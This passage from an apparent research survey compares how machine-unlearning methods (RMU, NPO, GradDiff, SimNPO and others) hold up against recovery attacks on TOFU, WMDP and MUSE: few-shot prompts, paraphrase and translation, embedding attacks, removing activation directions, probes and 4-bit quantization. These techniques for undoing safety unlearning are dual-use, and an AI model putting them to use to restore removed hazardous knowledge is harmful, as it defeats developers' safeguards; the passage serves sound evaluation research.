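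The threshold matters most for RMU. Three of the ten audited replies came from the RMU model, with scores of 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214. In two of them, the model describes a novelist as an expert on computer programming, and one of those two counts as a leak. At a threshold of 0.25, none of the three would count as a leak. If many of RMU's other replies score in this range, RMU could rank last because it gives fluent wrong answers that happen to repeat words from the question.

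This may also explain why RMU has the second-lowest success rate in Rybak and colleagues' TOFU results and the highest here. Their judge was much stricter, and their RMU model answered at least some plain questions with gibberish, which no judge would credit. They also used a smaller model and had it unlearn 20 authors, so the two RMU models were probably quite different to begin with.

Some of the leakage is real. Several audited replies reproduce an invented author's biography almost word for word, which no model could do by guessing. If guessable questions explained most of the successes, the same questions should also have leaked under every method, but the leakage scores of different methods correlate only weakly (at most 0.29) across the 320 combinations of question and style. All four methods therefore leave recoverable knowledge behind, but these results are weak grounds for ranking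 them.

### Five worked examples

Few-shot prompting avoids several of these problems. The attacker puts a few questions with their correct answers before the target question and lets the model continue the pattern. This requires no gradients, search or judge, but the attacker must know some answers in the same field. If the examples don't contain or imply the answer to the new question, a recovered answer must come from the model.

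Sondej and colleagues ran this test on WMDP-Bio with five or ten examples drawn at random from questions outside the test set. They tuned each method against the five-example attack while limiting how far unlearning could shift the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. RepSelect is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | Five | Ten | Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | Five | Ten |
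|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 | 0.102 | 0.163 | 0.222 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.215 | 0.097 | 0.222 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.228 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.223 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.246 |

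On Llama, NPO reduced the score from 0.495 to 0.139, but adding five examples to the prompt raised it to 0.511, almost the same as the original model's score with those examples. UNDIAL failed in the same way. Scores for SimNPO, RMU and GradDiff rose by less than 0.1, although GradDiff had not made the model forget much.

One possible reason is that NPO mainly suppresses the way an answer begins. Yoon and colleagues found this kind of suppression on TOFU, where supplying the opening words of an answer brought back the right name. Worked examples could have a similar effect by making the model likely to start an answer in the right format. But this explanation wouldn't account for why SimNPO, a very similar method, holds up much better.

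Che and colleagues had dropped long prompts full of worked examples from their tests because the attack kept failing. That is compatible with the collapse of NPO and UNDIAL here, because they tested RMU and GradDiff but neither of those two methods.

The order is different on Qwen, where RMU comes first among the standard methods and, with ten examples, the other four score no better than the model without unlearning. Before any examples, three of the methods score higher than the original model, so these unlearned models were not suppressing the answers to ordinary prompts. The order changes again when the target is a tendency instead of knowledge. Sondej and colleagues trained Llama not to give harmful answers about animal abuse. Five examples raised RMU's score from 0.004 to 0.178, close to the original model's 0.200, while SimNPO's stayed at 0.031.

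Sondej and colleagues label the biology scores as accuracy in the table but elsewhere describe them as the average probability per token of the correct answer, so it is not entirely clear what the scores measure. If they are multiple-choice accuracies, a model that doesn't know the material but has just seen five examples of the format should score about 0.25, and RepSelect's 0.001 would mean that the model had stopped choosing among the options. If they are token probabilities, 0.001 is still probably lower than such a model would score, because grammar and context make many words in an answer fairly predictable. RepSelect clearly blocks this attack, but the model it produces does not behave like one that never learned the material.

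### Paraphrase and translation

An attacker can paraphrase a question without special access or knowledge. If the reworded question gets the answer, the unlearning method has suppressed a way of asking more than the fact. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) tests four rewritten versions of each WMDP cybersecurity question, including a hypothetical scenario and a short story. Accuracy with the paper's own method, SSPU, was at or below 25% on all four versions and always lower than with RMU. The gap was small on the original questions, at 23.9% for SSPU and 27.1% for RMU. Because the four versions were fixed in advance, the results are only weak evidence of how either method would fare against an attacker who keeps rewording until something works.

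In their tests on "Who's Harry Potter", Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, which changes nearly every word while keeping the meaning. Familiarity fell sharply for both the unlearned model and the original. The unlearned model still scored lower, which suggests that the unlearning carried over to the other languages. But Llama-2 had so little knowledge in those languages that there wasn't much to recover.

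Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and asked all four unlearned models without using a jailbreak. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

Gupta and colleagues point out that these figures are not comparable with the 73% to 84% for English jailbreaks. The translated questions had no adversarial framing, and a reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which depends on the words it shares with a reference answer, exceeded 0.3. If the researchers compared Hindi or Arabic replies with English reference answers, even a perfect answer would have scored close to zero. The methods also have identical leak rates in every language except French, where they differ by one reply, so the leaks may depend more on the questions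 than on the unlearning. The comparison omits the unprotected model's score on the same translations, which would help to settle this.

TOFU is a poor benchmark for testing attacks that translate the prompt. The model learns about TOFU's invented authors from English text in a short round of fine-tuning, so it may never have been able to describe them in Japanese. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) both use a French translation of TOFU as an attack, so they have the same limitation.

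Translation should matter more when a model learned a fact in several languages and the developer unlearned it in only one. Sondej and colleagues provide indirect evidence from Llama-3.2-1B, where they compared the weight gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with the gradients for other sentences. The cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the German and Spanish translations and much lower for the Russian and Portuguese ones. If the gradients have similar lengths, a small step that suppresses the English sentence would suppress the German one about half as strongly and the Russian one hardly at all. Portuguese scored much lower than Spanish even though the two languages are closely related, so shared tokens seem to matter more than related grammar.

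The same measurement gave 0.84 for sentences about other countries' capitals. An English edit would therefore suppress the capital of Spain in English more than the capital of France in German, even though it is supposed to remove only the fact about France.

Sondej and colleagues didn't unlearn anything in this experiment, and none of these studies compares unlearning in one language with unlearning in several. The direct results for hazardous knowledge are mixed. Che and colleagues found that translating WMDP questions consistently recovered nothing, while Rybak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jang and colleagues in which translation and paraphrase restored a large share of suppressed facts.

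### When gibberish looks like resistance

A nonsense reply reveals nothing, so a judge counts it as a successful defence. In Rybak and colleagues' published examples, the GradDiff model answers a plain TOFU question with a long run of quotation marks and line breaks, and the RMU model answers one with a string of capital letters. On TOFU, attacks succeed least often against these two methods.

Gibberish also weakens the attack. The search keeps the prompts whose replies come closest to the answer. If every reply is nonsense, every prompt scores zero and the attacking model can't tell which prompts to improve. The search can then fail on a question that the unlearned model would have answered if given a better prompt. In both published examples, a rewritten question eventually got a fluent and correct reply, so the unlearned model could still answer.

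Multiple-choice tests can hide the same problem, because a broken model still gives one letter the highest probability. In both of Rybak and colleagues' examples for SimNPO on WMDP-Bio, the model gives option B a probability above 80% on the plain question. Two examples are too few to show that it favours B regardless of the question, but a model that did would score near 25%, and rewording the question would rarely change its answer. The attack's low success rates against SimNPO and GradDiff on WMDP-Bio may partly reflect this insensitivity. An IDK model whose answers still depend on the question would look worse under the same attack, even if it had forgotten just as much.

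A model that never saw the material would normally give a fluent wrong answer. Evaluators could report how many replies are coherent as well as how many are correct, and ask harmless questions on neighbouring topics to see how far the damage extends. They could also try a different kind of attack. GradDiff's accuracy barely changed under Che and colleagues' prompts, but tampering restored most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed, so its resistance to prompts did not show that the knowledge was gone.

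Against an attacker who can only write prompts, a model that answers with gibberish protects as well as one that lacks the knowledge, until a prompt gets past the gibberish. RR is more interesting because Che and colleagues' prompts hardly affected it and the model could still hold a conversation. Rybak, Gupta, Sondej and their respective colleagues all left RR out of their tests, so nobody has shown whether it would survive a search through thousands of rewritten questions.

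## Is the removed knowledge still readable inside the model?

A model that answers every prompt with a refusal or gibberish may still have the right answer in its intermediate layers. Anyone with the weights can look for it by reading the activations at each layer, or by altering them as the model runs and checking whether the model outputs the answer.

### What a probe can show

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts something from that vector, such as which of four options is correct. It computes a score for each option, $Wh+b$, and picks the highest. The evaluator fits $W$ and $b$ on questions with known answers and tests the probe on new questions. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains a separate probe at each layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A related technique,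 the logit lens, needs no training. The model's output matrix normally turns the last layer's activations into words, and the logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer.

If a probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-6.9B, with no unlearning involved. After 512 training steps, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose the correct verb form only at chance.

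A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because it reads the activations that one prompt produces, whereas the knowledge is in the weights. If an early layer garbles the question, the later layers never retrieve the answer, so the probe finds nothing even if the fact is still in the weights.

Altering the activations tests whether the model can still use the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. An evaluator can perturb the prompt's embeddings or remove one direction from the activations at each layer. The model's own layers must then produce the answer. If they do, the model can still answer under those conditions, but a user may not be able to get the answer by typing a prompt.

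### Early attacks on embeddings

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) introduced embedding attacks on unlearned language models. They added one to 20 artificial vectors to each prompt and optimized them to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer. On 55 Harry Potter questions, the original Llama-2 scored 34.5% and the unlearned "Who's Harry Potter" model scored 3.6%. The best attack raised that to 30.9%. Vectors optimized on a quarter of the questions still reached 28.6% on the rest, so they can't simply have contained the answers.

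Much of this recovery came from repeated attempts, though. An attack counted as successful if the right answer appeared in any of many replies, including text decoded from intermediate layers, while the original model had one try. Sampling 100 replies with no attack reached 27.8%. Combining sampling with the embedding attack reached 38.2%, more than the original model's score.

On TOFU, gradient ascent and GradDiff were equally weak against the attacks, which roughly doubled the word overlap with the true answers, from 0.28 to as much as 0.53 for gradient ascent and from 0.26 to 0.54 for GradDiff.

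### Five attacks on three models

Łucki and colleagues ran five attacks on each of their Zephyr-7B models, including the five-text fine-tuning attack. They used the RMU model that the method's developers had released publicly, and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves on questions that a GPT-4 model wrote from the WMDP papers. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent, with fine-tuning on two kinds of text.

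| Attack | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing a direction at each layer | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimized prefix | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning selected weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, five forget-set texts | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning, ten retain-set texts | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

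RMU has the lowest score of the three methods under the logit lens, so an evaluator who only read the activations would have ranked it first, but it has the highest score under every other attack.

To find a direction to remove, the researchers averaged the activations on forget questions in the original and the unlearned model and took the difference at each layer $l$:

$$\mathbf r_l=\bar h_l^{\,\text{unlearned}}-\bar h_l^{\,\text{original}},\qquad h_l'=h_l-(h_l\cdot\hat{\mathbf r}_l)\,\hat{\mathbf r}_l$$

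Here $\hat{\mathbf r}_l$ is $\mathbf r_l$ scaled to length one. The operation deletes one component from each activation and doesn't change the weights, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the answers to 1,273 questions. RMU's return to 64.7%, with MMLU still at 57.3%, is therefore strong evidence that its weights had kept nearly all the knowledge it was meant to remove.

An attacker who already had the original model would not need this attack, so the researchers also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on forget questions with those on ordinary text. Accuracy reached 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO. The researchers tried two kinds of ordinary text, and each figure is the better of the two results.

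NPO's low score under direction removal may partly reflect damage from the attack, because its MMLU score fell from 52.1% to 45.6%. NPO also recovered more from ten harmless texts than from five hazardous ones, and fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set texts fully restored all three models. (Feng and colleagues attribute RMU's 62.4% to retain-set samples, but those five texts came from the forget set.)

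NPO's lead also mostly disappeared on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 42.6%. Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts brought NPO and DPO to 40.0% and RMU to 41.7%.

A model can regain its multiple-choice score without becoming usable. Some optimized prefixes restored most of the RMU model's accuracy but left its written answers unreadable, and others produced fluent answers that were often wrong.

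### Why RMU and NPO fail differently

RMU disturbs the activations by changing only layers 5 to 7. In one prompt that Łucki and colleagues examined, the activations at layer 7 nearly all pointed the same way from the first hazardous word fragment on, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The logit lens recovers almost nothing from the layers above because the disturbance overwhelms the signal from the question.

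RMU did not edit the model's upper layers. Once an attacker removes the shared direction, these layers can process the question again, and the model answers much as it did before unlearning. Removing the direction at layers 5 to 7 restored all the lost accuracy, and removing it at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%.

Preventing the disturbance also works. The researchers made small edits to each question until its activations no longer moved far in RMU's direction. At one setting, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model's accuracy on the same edited questions. Supplying the beginning of a correct answer had worked in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU tests, but it did not help here because the question had already triggered the disturbance.

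NPO has no target vector, so training can make the forget text less likely by changing any weights, and the changes need not share a direction. Removing a direction at a single layer raised NPO and DPO to at most 38%, well below the result of removing one at every layer. NPO's answers also remained somewhat more readable at the intermediate layers, which makes sense because its loss does not target those layers.

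In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the unlearned model had almost the same activations as before unlearning in the first two thirds of its layers and diverged sharply only in the last third, which fits this account. But similar activations don't prove that a particular fact survived, since a small component of the activations could carry it.

NPO also seems to change more of the model's behavior outside the forget set than RMU does. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) compared RMU and NPO versions of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. NPO's written answers differed more from the original model's than RMU's did, even on MMLU questions where both models still chose the right option. This may be part of why NPO is harder to undo with one simple edit.

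### Is unlearning just refusal training?

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not fundamentally different from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Both kinds of model depended on particular directions in their activations and on a small share of their weights (0.9% for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO). Both also recovered quickly after fine-tuning on unrelated text, and in both cases a single prefix worked across many questions.

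This similarity comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The DPO training pairs used the correct option as the rejected answer, so training lowered its probability directly, much as NPO does. A chat model trained to refuse harmful requests in general might still give the correct letter the highest probability of the four, in which case it would fail this test before any attack.

The DPO models show how shallow such training can be. An early version trained only on chat-formatted prompts scored 28.7% with that formatting and 46.8% without it.

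Unlearned models don't all suppress knowledge through the same mechanism as refusal. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, looked for a refusal direction in models unlearned with RMU, NPO, GradDiff, IDK+AP and two variants. It found a clean one only in ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, where removing the direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero. There is still strong evidence that these methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights.

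### Probes that write answers

Linear probes and the logit lens usually test whether a model can pick the right option. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new output matrix at each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own, so that the probe could generate whole answers.

They begin with a proof that outputs can hide information. Suppose that moving the last activation $h$ along a direction $v$ raises the scores of all tokens equally, so that $Wv=\lambda\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Then for any amount $\alpha$,

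$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W(h+\alpha v)+b\big)=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

because softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. The activation could encode a secret along $v$ without any effect on the output. This proves that such hiding is possible, but not that any unlearning method does it.

For almost every method, probes on TOFU recovered more of the removed knowledge from the hidden layers than appeared in the models' outputs. On MUSE-News, the outputs contained almost no verbatim text, but the probes recovered a significant amount from several layers.

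On WMDP-Bio, the probes recovered a lot of knowledge from GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO models whose written answers scored close to zero. RMU was substantially more vulnerable than its multiple-choice results suggest. It had scored 31.2% on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and had looked robust to linear probes in Li and colleagues' original tests.

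Unlike the logit lens, a trained output matrix can learn to ignore the direction that RMU adds. That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe is also trained and could learn the same thing. The new probes also had many more labels to learn from, since every token of every training answer is a label.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a model to resist these probes, starting from NPO's loss. If readable activations help an attacker relearn, this training should make relearning harder. After relearning on MUSE-News, their model, PARS, scored 26.8 on verbatim recall, against 41.5 for NPO and 41.3 for NPO+SAM. The paper reports reductions of 61% for verbatim recall and 19% for knowledge relative to NPO+SAM, but the scores in its table work out to about 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO tied after relearning.

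### Evidence that RMU leaves little to read

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about RMU. It uses an internal readout to test whether a model recognizes material it once knew. It then compares the score with a baseline from items the model does not know, which helps separate retained knowledge from the score the readout would produce anyway.

| Model | Before | After RMU | After NPO | Unknown items |
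|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.39 | – | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.51 | – |

The same readout scored 0.90 on a model trained with circuit breakers, the safety method behind RR, and 0.85 on questions where a model had learned to conceal its knowledge. Knowledge can survive in the weights even when a readout detects little of it. Łucki and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy from an RMU version of Zephyr by removing directions from its activations, so the paper's description of low scores after unlearning as erasure is too strong for RMU.

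*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) combined probes with tests of outputs and token scores on eight unlearning methods. It also rates RMU and TAR as robust and ELM as vulnerable. So RMU usually does well against small probes, the logit lens and this internal readout. NPO does slightly worse, and the knowledge is much easier to read after refusal training. RMU loses much of its advantage when the probe writes answers.

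The order can also depend on how the evaluator scores the decoded text. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) scored models unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff, refusal training and NPO before and after probing. The models' order stayed most consistent when they were scored by extraction strength. On data the models were meant to keep, scores for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, were negatively correlated before and after probing.

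### When the probe learns the answers itself

A probe trained on many labels can learn the subject from those labels, which can make it look as if the knowledge is still in the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on the answers to 80% of the forget questions and tested them on the other 20%. Each of their probes for Zephyr has about 130 million weights, while a linear probe that chooses among four letters has about 16,000. Training one of their probes at the last layer amounts to in-domain relearning with the rest of the model frozen.

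Testing the probe on new questions prevents it from memorizing the test answers, but it can still learn them from related questions. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the split was random, the probe was trained on about 16 questions about each author it was later tested on, and TOFU's answers often repeat an author's name or other details. Running the same probe on a model never trained on those authors would show how much it can learn this way. Deeb and Roger ran a similar control for their fine-tuning attack.

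A probe can also learn to detect something other than correctness. *LUMOS* takes the correct answers from the benchmark and, where possible, the incorrect ones from the model's own output, so a classifier might separate them partly by style.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains its probe without any deleted material. Its models learn an artificial grammar, and fine-tuning then removes some of the rules. The probe learns to identify a symbol from sequences that use only the kept rules, and is then tested on sequences where a deleted rule for the same symbol replaces one of the kept rules. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules the same way as the kept ones, so this test may miss knowledge that survives in a different form.

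For WMDP, the equivalent would be to train the probe on harmless biology questions and test it on hazardous ones. RMU would probably still appear effective, because its disturbance occurs mainly on hazardous text and the probe would have had little chance to learn to ignore it.

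## What do quantization, pruning and weight noise do to the ranking?

Removing a direction from the activations can restore an unlearned model's answers, so the knowledge often remains in the weights. Disturbing the weights may therefore bring it back without any training data. Quantization, which is routine, disturbs them by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and weight noise adds a small random number to each one. In their simplest forms, none of these methods requires knowing what the developer tried to remove.

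### Why rounding can undo an edit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, start from a standard formula for rounding a block of weights $\mathbf w$ to $N$ bits:

$$Q(\mathbf w)=\Delta\cdot\operatorname{Round}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|\mathbf w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

The step size $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring values that a rounded weight can take. If the largest weight in the block is 0.2, the step is $0.2/8=0.025$ at 4 bits and $0.2/128\approx0.0016$ at 8 bits.

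Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.030 to 0.031. At 4 bits both values round to 0.025, so the edit disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.0297 and 0.0313, so it survives. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, an update of 0.001 changes the rounded value of 64% of them at 8 bits but only 4% at 4 bits.

Unlearning updates are often this small because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's general ability. The usual rate on MUSE is $10^{-5}$, while Llama 3 8B's pretraining rate peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$. AdamW, the usual optimizer, rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so at $10^{-5}$ a change of 0.001 takes roughly 100 steps in the same direction. If nearly all the unlearned model's weights round to the same 4-bit values as the original's, the two quantized models are almost the same.

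An update smaller than the step size can survive rounding if the weight is close to a rounding boundary, although Zhang and colleagues write that it must exceed the step size. A tiny push then moves the weight by the full step of 0.025, which is 25 times the original update. On average, these few jumps make up for the many updates that vanish, so the total change stays about the same but falls on whichever weights were near a boundary. At 4 bits, rounding also typically shifts weights by 0.007, seven times the update. Whether the forgetting survives may therefore depend on how precise the edit has to be, as well as on how large it is.

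### Recovery at 4 bits on news and books

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on both MUSE datasets (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels). They ran each method either alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL penalty that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set is called GradDiff.

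At full precision, models trained with the four variants that protect the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Quantizing to 8 bits hardly changed the scores, but at 4 bits the average rose to 83%. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave much the same results as plain rounding.

The 83% seems to be a share of what the original model knows after the same rounding, since Zhang and colleagues calculate the 89% for one of the variants that way. This is a fair comparison, because the original model also loses some knowledge when it is rounded. The table gives their results for the novels, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct text.

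| Model | Verbatim text, full | 4-bit | Answers about the books, full | 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
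| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 50.4 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

The scores for retained knowledge are the clearest sign that rounding removed the edit. Rounding normally makes a model worse, but it raised these scores for three of the four protected models, and all four ended within three points of the rounded original. NPO without protection had destroyed the model's retained knowledge, and rounding restored some of it. Gradient ascent without protection, which the table omits, scored zero on all three measures at every precision, so it resisted quantization only because the model no longer worked at all.

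The verbatim scores are better for ranking the methods than the question-answering scores, because after rounding the original model answers only 13 points better than a model that never saw the novels. GradDiff has a verbatim score of 17.9, where lower is better, against 66.0 for NPO with the same retain training. This is close to the score of the model trained without the novels. GradDiff also does better on the news articles, at 25.0 against 33.2. However, before rounding, GradDiff had already lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than NPO had on both datasets, so its edit may have survived partly because it was harsher.

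### A table that points the other way

Fan and colleagues repeated the test with NPO and RMU on the novels and on WMDP. They measured utility as retained knowledge for the novels and as MMLU accuracy for WMDP.

| Benchmark and method | Forget score, full | 8-bit | 4-bit | Utility, full | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
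| MUSE Books, RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

NPO fails on the novels much as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. RMU appears to forget more after quantization, but it also loses 57% of its retained knowledge, compared with about 25% for the original model in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A model that got this much worse at questions about related material would score lower on the novels whether or not it had forgotten them. RMU's better post-attack score here therefore isn't good evidence that it resists quantization.

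Zhang and colleagues also tried RMU on the novels and got the opposite result. At 4 bits, its score for answers rose from 0.0 to 29.3, and verbatim recall rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Their RMU model had lost all its retained knowledge before rounding, and rounding brought its retained-knowledge score back to 41.8. Rounding therefore repaired a broken RMU model in this study but broke a working one in the other. The two teams may have used different training settings or 4-bit formats, and it is unclear from these results which outcome is typical of RMU.

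On WMDP, rounding doesn't weaken either method's forgetting. For NPO, the multiple-choice test probably didn't miss a recovery. Unlearning had already lowered NPO's MMLU accuracy a good deal, and rounding left it at 0.46. If rounding had undone the unlearning, some of the lost ability should have returned too, as it did on MUSE.

Fan and colleagues also found no recovery after quantization on Qwen2.5-14B. NPO's WMDP accuracy stayed at 0.36, while RMU's fell from 0.32 to 0.29. They count RMU as the more robust of the two, but neither model regained accuracy, and RMU's score was already lower before quantization.

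### Why WMDP might be different

The size of the updates could explain the difference. Fan and colleagues unlearned WMDP in 125 steps at learning rates of up to $5\times10^{-5}$, so a weight could move by about 0.006, a quarter of the 4-bit step in the example above, if every step moved it in the same direction. The actual changes were probably much smaller because steps partly cancel out, but they could still have been larger than those on MUSE.

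A small, unreviewed replication on TOFU supports this explanation. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the average probability of the correct answer, which was 0.99 for the original model and 0.10 for a model trained without the forgotten authors. Quantizing to 4 bits raised this probability from 0.03 to 0.67 for GradDiff and from 0.07 to 0.65 for RMU, but only from 0.09 to 0.21 for SimNPO. SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU. With only three methods, this could be a coincidence. The write-up also gives the wrong number of authors in TOFU, so its figures need some caution.

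Update size alone doesn't explain why the inserted knowledge itself survives rounding. The MUSE models learned the novels through fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$, the same learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used to unlearn them. Before rounding, the original model's verbatim score was 85.5 points above that of the model trained without the novels, and at 4 bits it was still 71.7 points above. Rounding therefore preserved most of one fine-tuning update while removing most of another. (On the news articles, the gap fell from 37.6 points to 15.7, so there the inserted text was much less durable.)

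One possible reason is that the forget and retain losses push the weights in opposing directions, so unlearning changes them less overall than the original fine-tuning did. Another is that the model may store a passage redundantly across many weights, while suppressing it without harming anything else may take a precise combination of small changes. Measuring the fine-tuning and unlearning updates separately would help distinguish these explanations.

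WMDP also tests knowledge from pretraining, whereas MUSE and TOFU test knowledge inserted afterwards. But pretraining knowledge can return after 4-bit quantization too, as Zhang and colleagues found in a further test on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people whom models already know. The scores below measure how much each model still knew, so lower is better.

| Model | Questions, full | 4-bit | Adversarial prompts, full | 4-bit |
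|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 27.6 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 68.6 |
| NPO | 36.1 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 44.0 |
| Refusal training | 25.7 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

NPO is the most robust method here, while adversarial prompts remove most of the effect of refusal training. So the source of the knowledge can't fully explain the WMDP results. Fan and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to quantization depends on both the benchmark and the unlearning objective, which fits the evidence better than a fixed ranking of methods.

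### Seven methods on TOFU

Khan and Sohel (2026) compare seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *DurableUn*. They keep the base model in 4 bits, train small added weights with LoRA, and then simulate further rounding. The methods include SalUn, which updates only the weights that matter most to the forget data, and AlphaEdit, which restricts an edit to directions that should not affect other knowledge. The table gives accuracy on TOFU.

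| Method | Forget set, before rounding | Simulated 8-bit | Simulated 4-bit | Retain set, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.541 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.510 |
| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.526 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.521 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.555 | 0.558 |
| RMU | 0.580 | 0.000 | 0.559 | 0.565 |
| NPO | 0.636 | 0.000 | 0.613 | 0.624 |

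Models trained with NPO, RMU and AlphaEdit had hardly forgotten anything, so the test can't show how well forgetting from these methods survives. All the methods used the same learning rate and number of steps, which evidently didn't suit these three.

Khan and Sohel call GradDiff the most fragile of the others because its score rises 18.9-fold, but that ratio is large mostly because the starting score is very small. GradDiff has the second-lowest score after rounding, and its rise of 0.143 is smaller than SCRUB's or gradient ascent's. SalUn scored 0.147 and 0.102 at 4 bits in two further runs with different random seeds, so much of its lead over GradDiff may be due to chance.

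The 8-bit results look wrong. Khan and Sohel interpret the zero accuracies at 8 bits as proof that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but NPO's accuracy falls from 0.636 to zero at 8 bits and only to 0.613 at 4 bits. The milder 8-bit rounding shouldn't erase answers that survive 4-bit rounding. Their 4-bit simulation sets a separate step size for each row of weights, while their 8-bit simulation uses one global step size. A single very large weight could then make the step so big that most other weights round to zero, which would break the model.

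Khan and Sohel also ran real quantization software after merging the added weights into the model, and their main finding disappeared. At 4 bits, forget accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.014 for gradient ascent and from 0.043 to 0.003 for GradDiff. At 8 bits it rose slightly, to 0.110 and 0.071. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to models with separate LoRA weights. Without retain accuracy for the merged models, it is hard to know whether they forgot more or got worse overall. This test, which shows no 4-bit recovery, is more relevant than the simulation to someone who downloads a merged model and compresses it.

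### Making the edit large enough to survive

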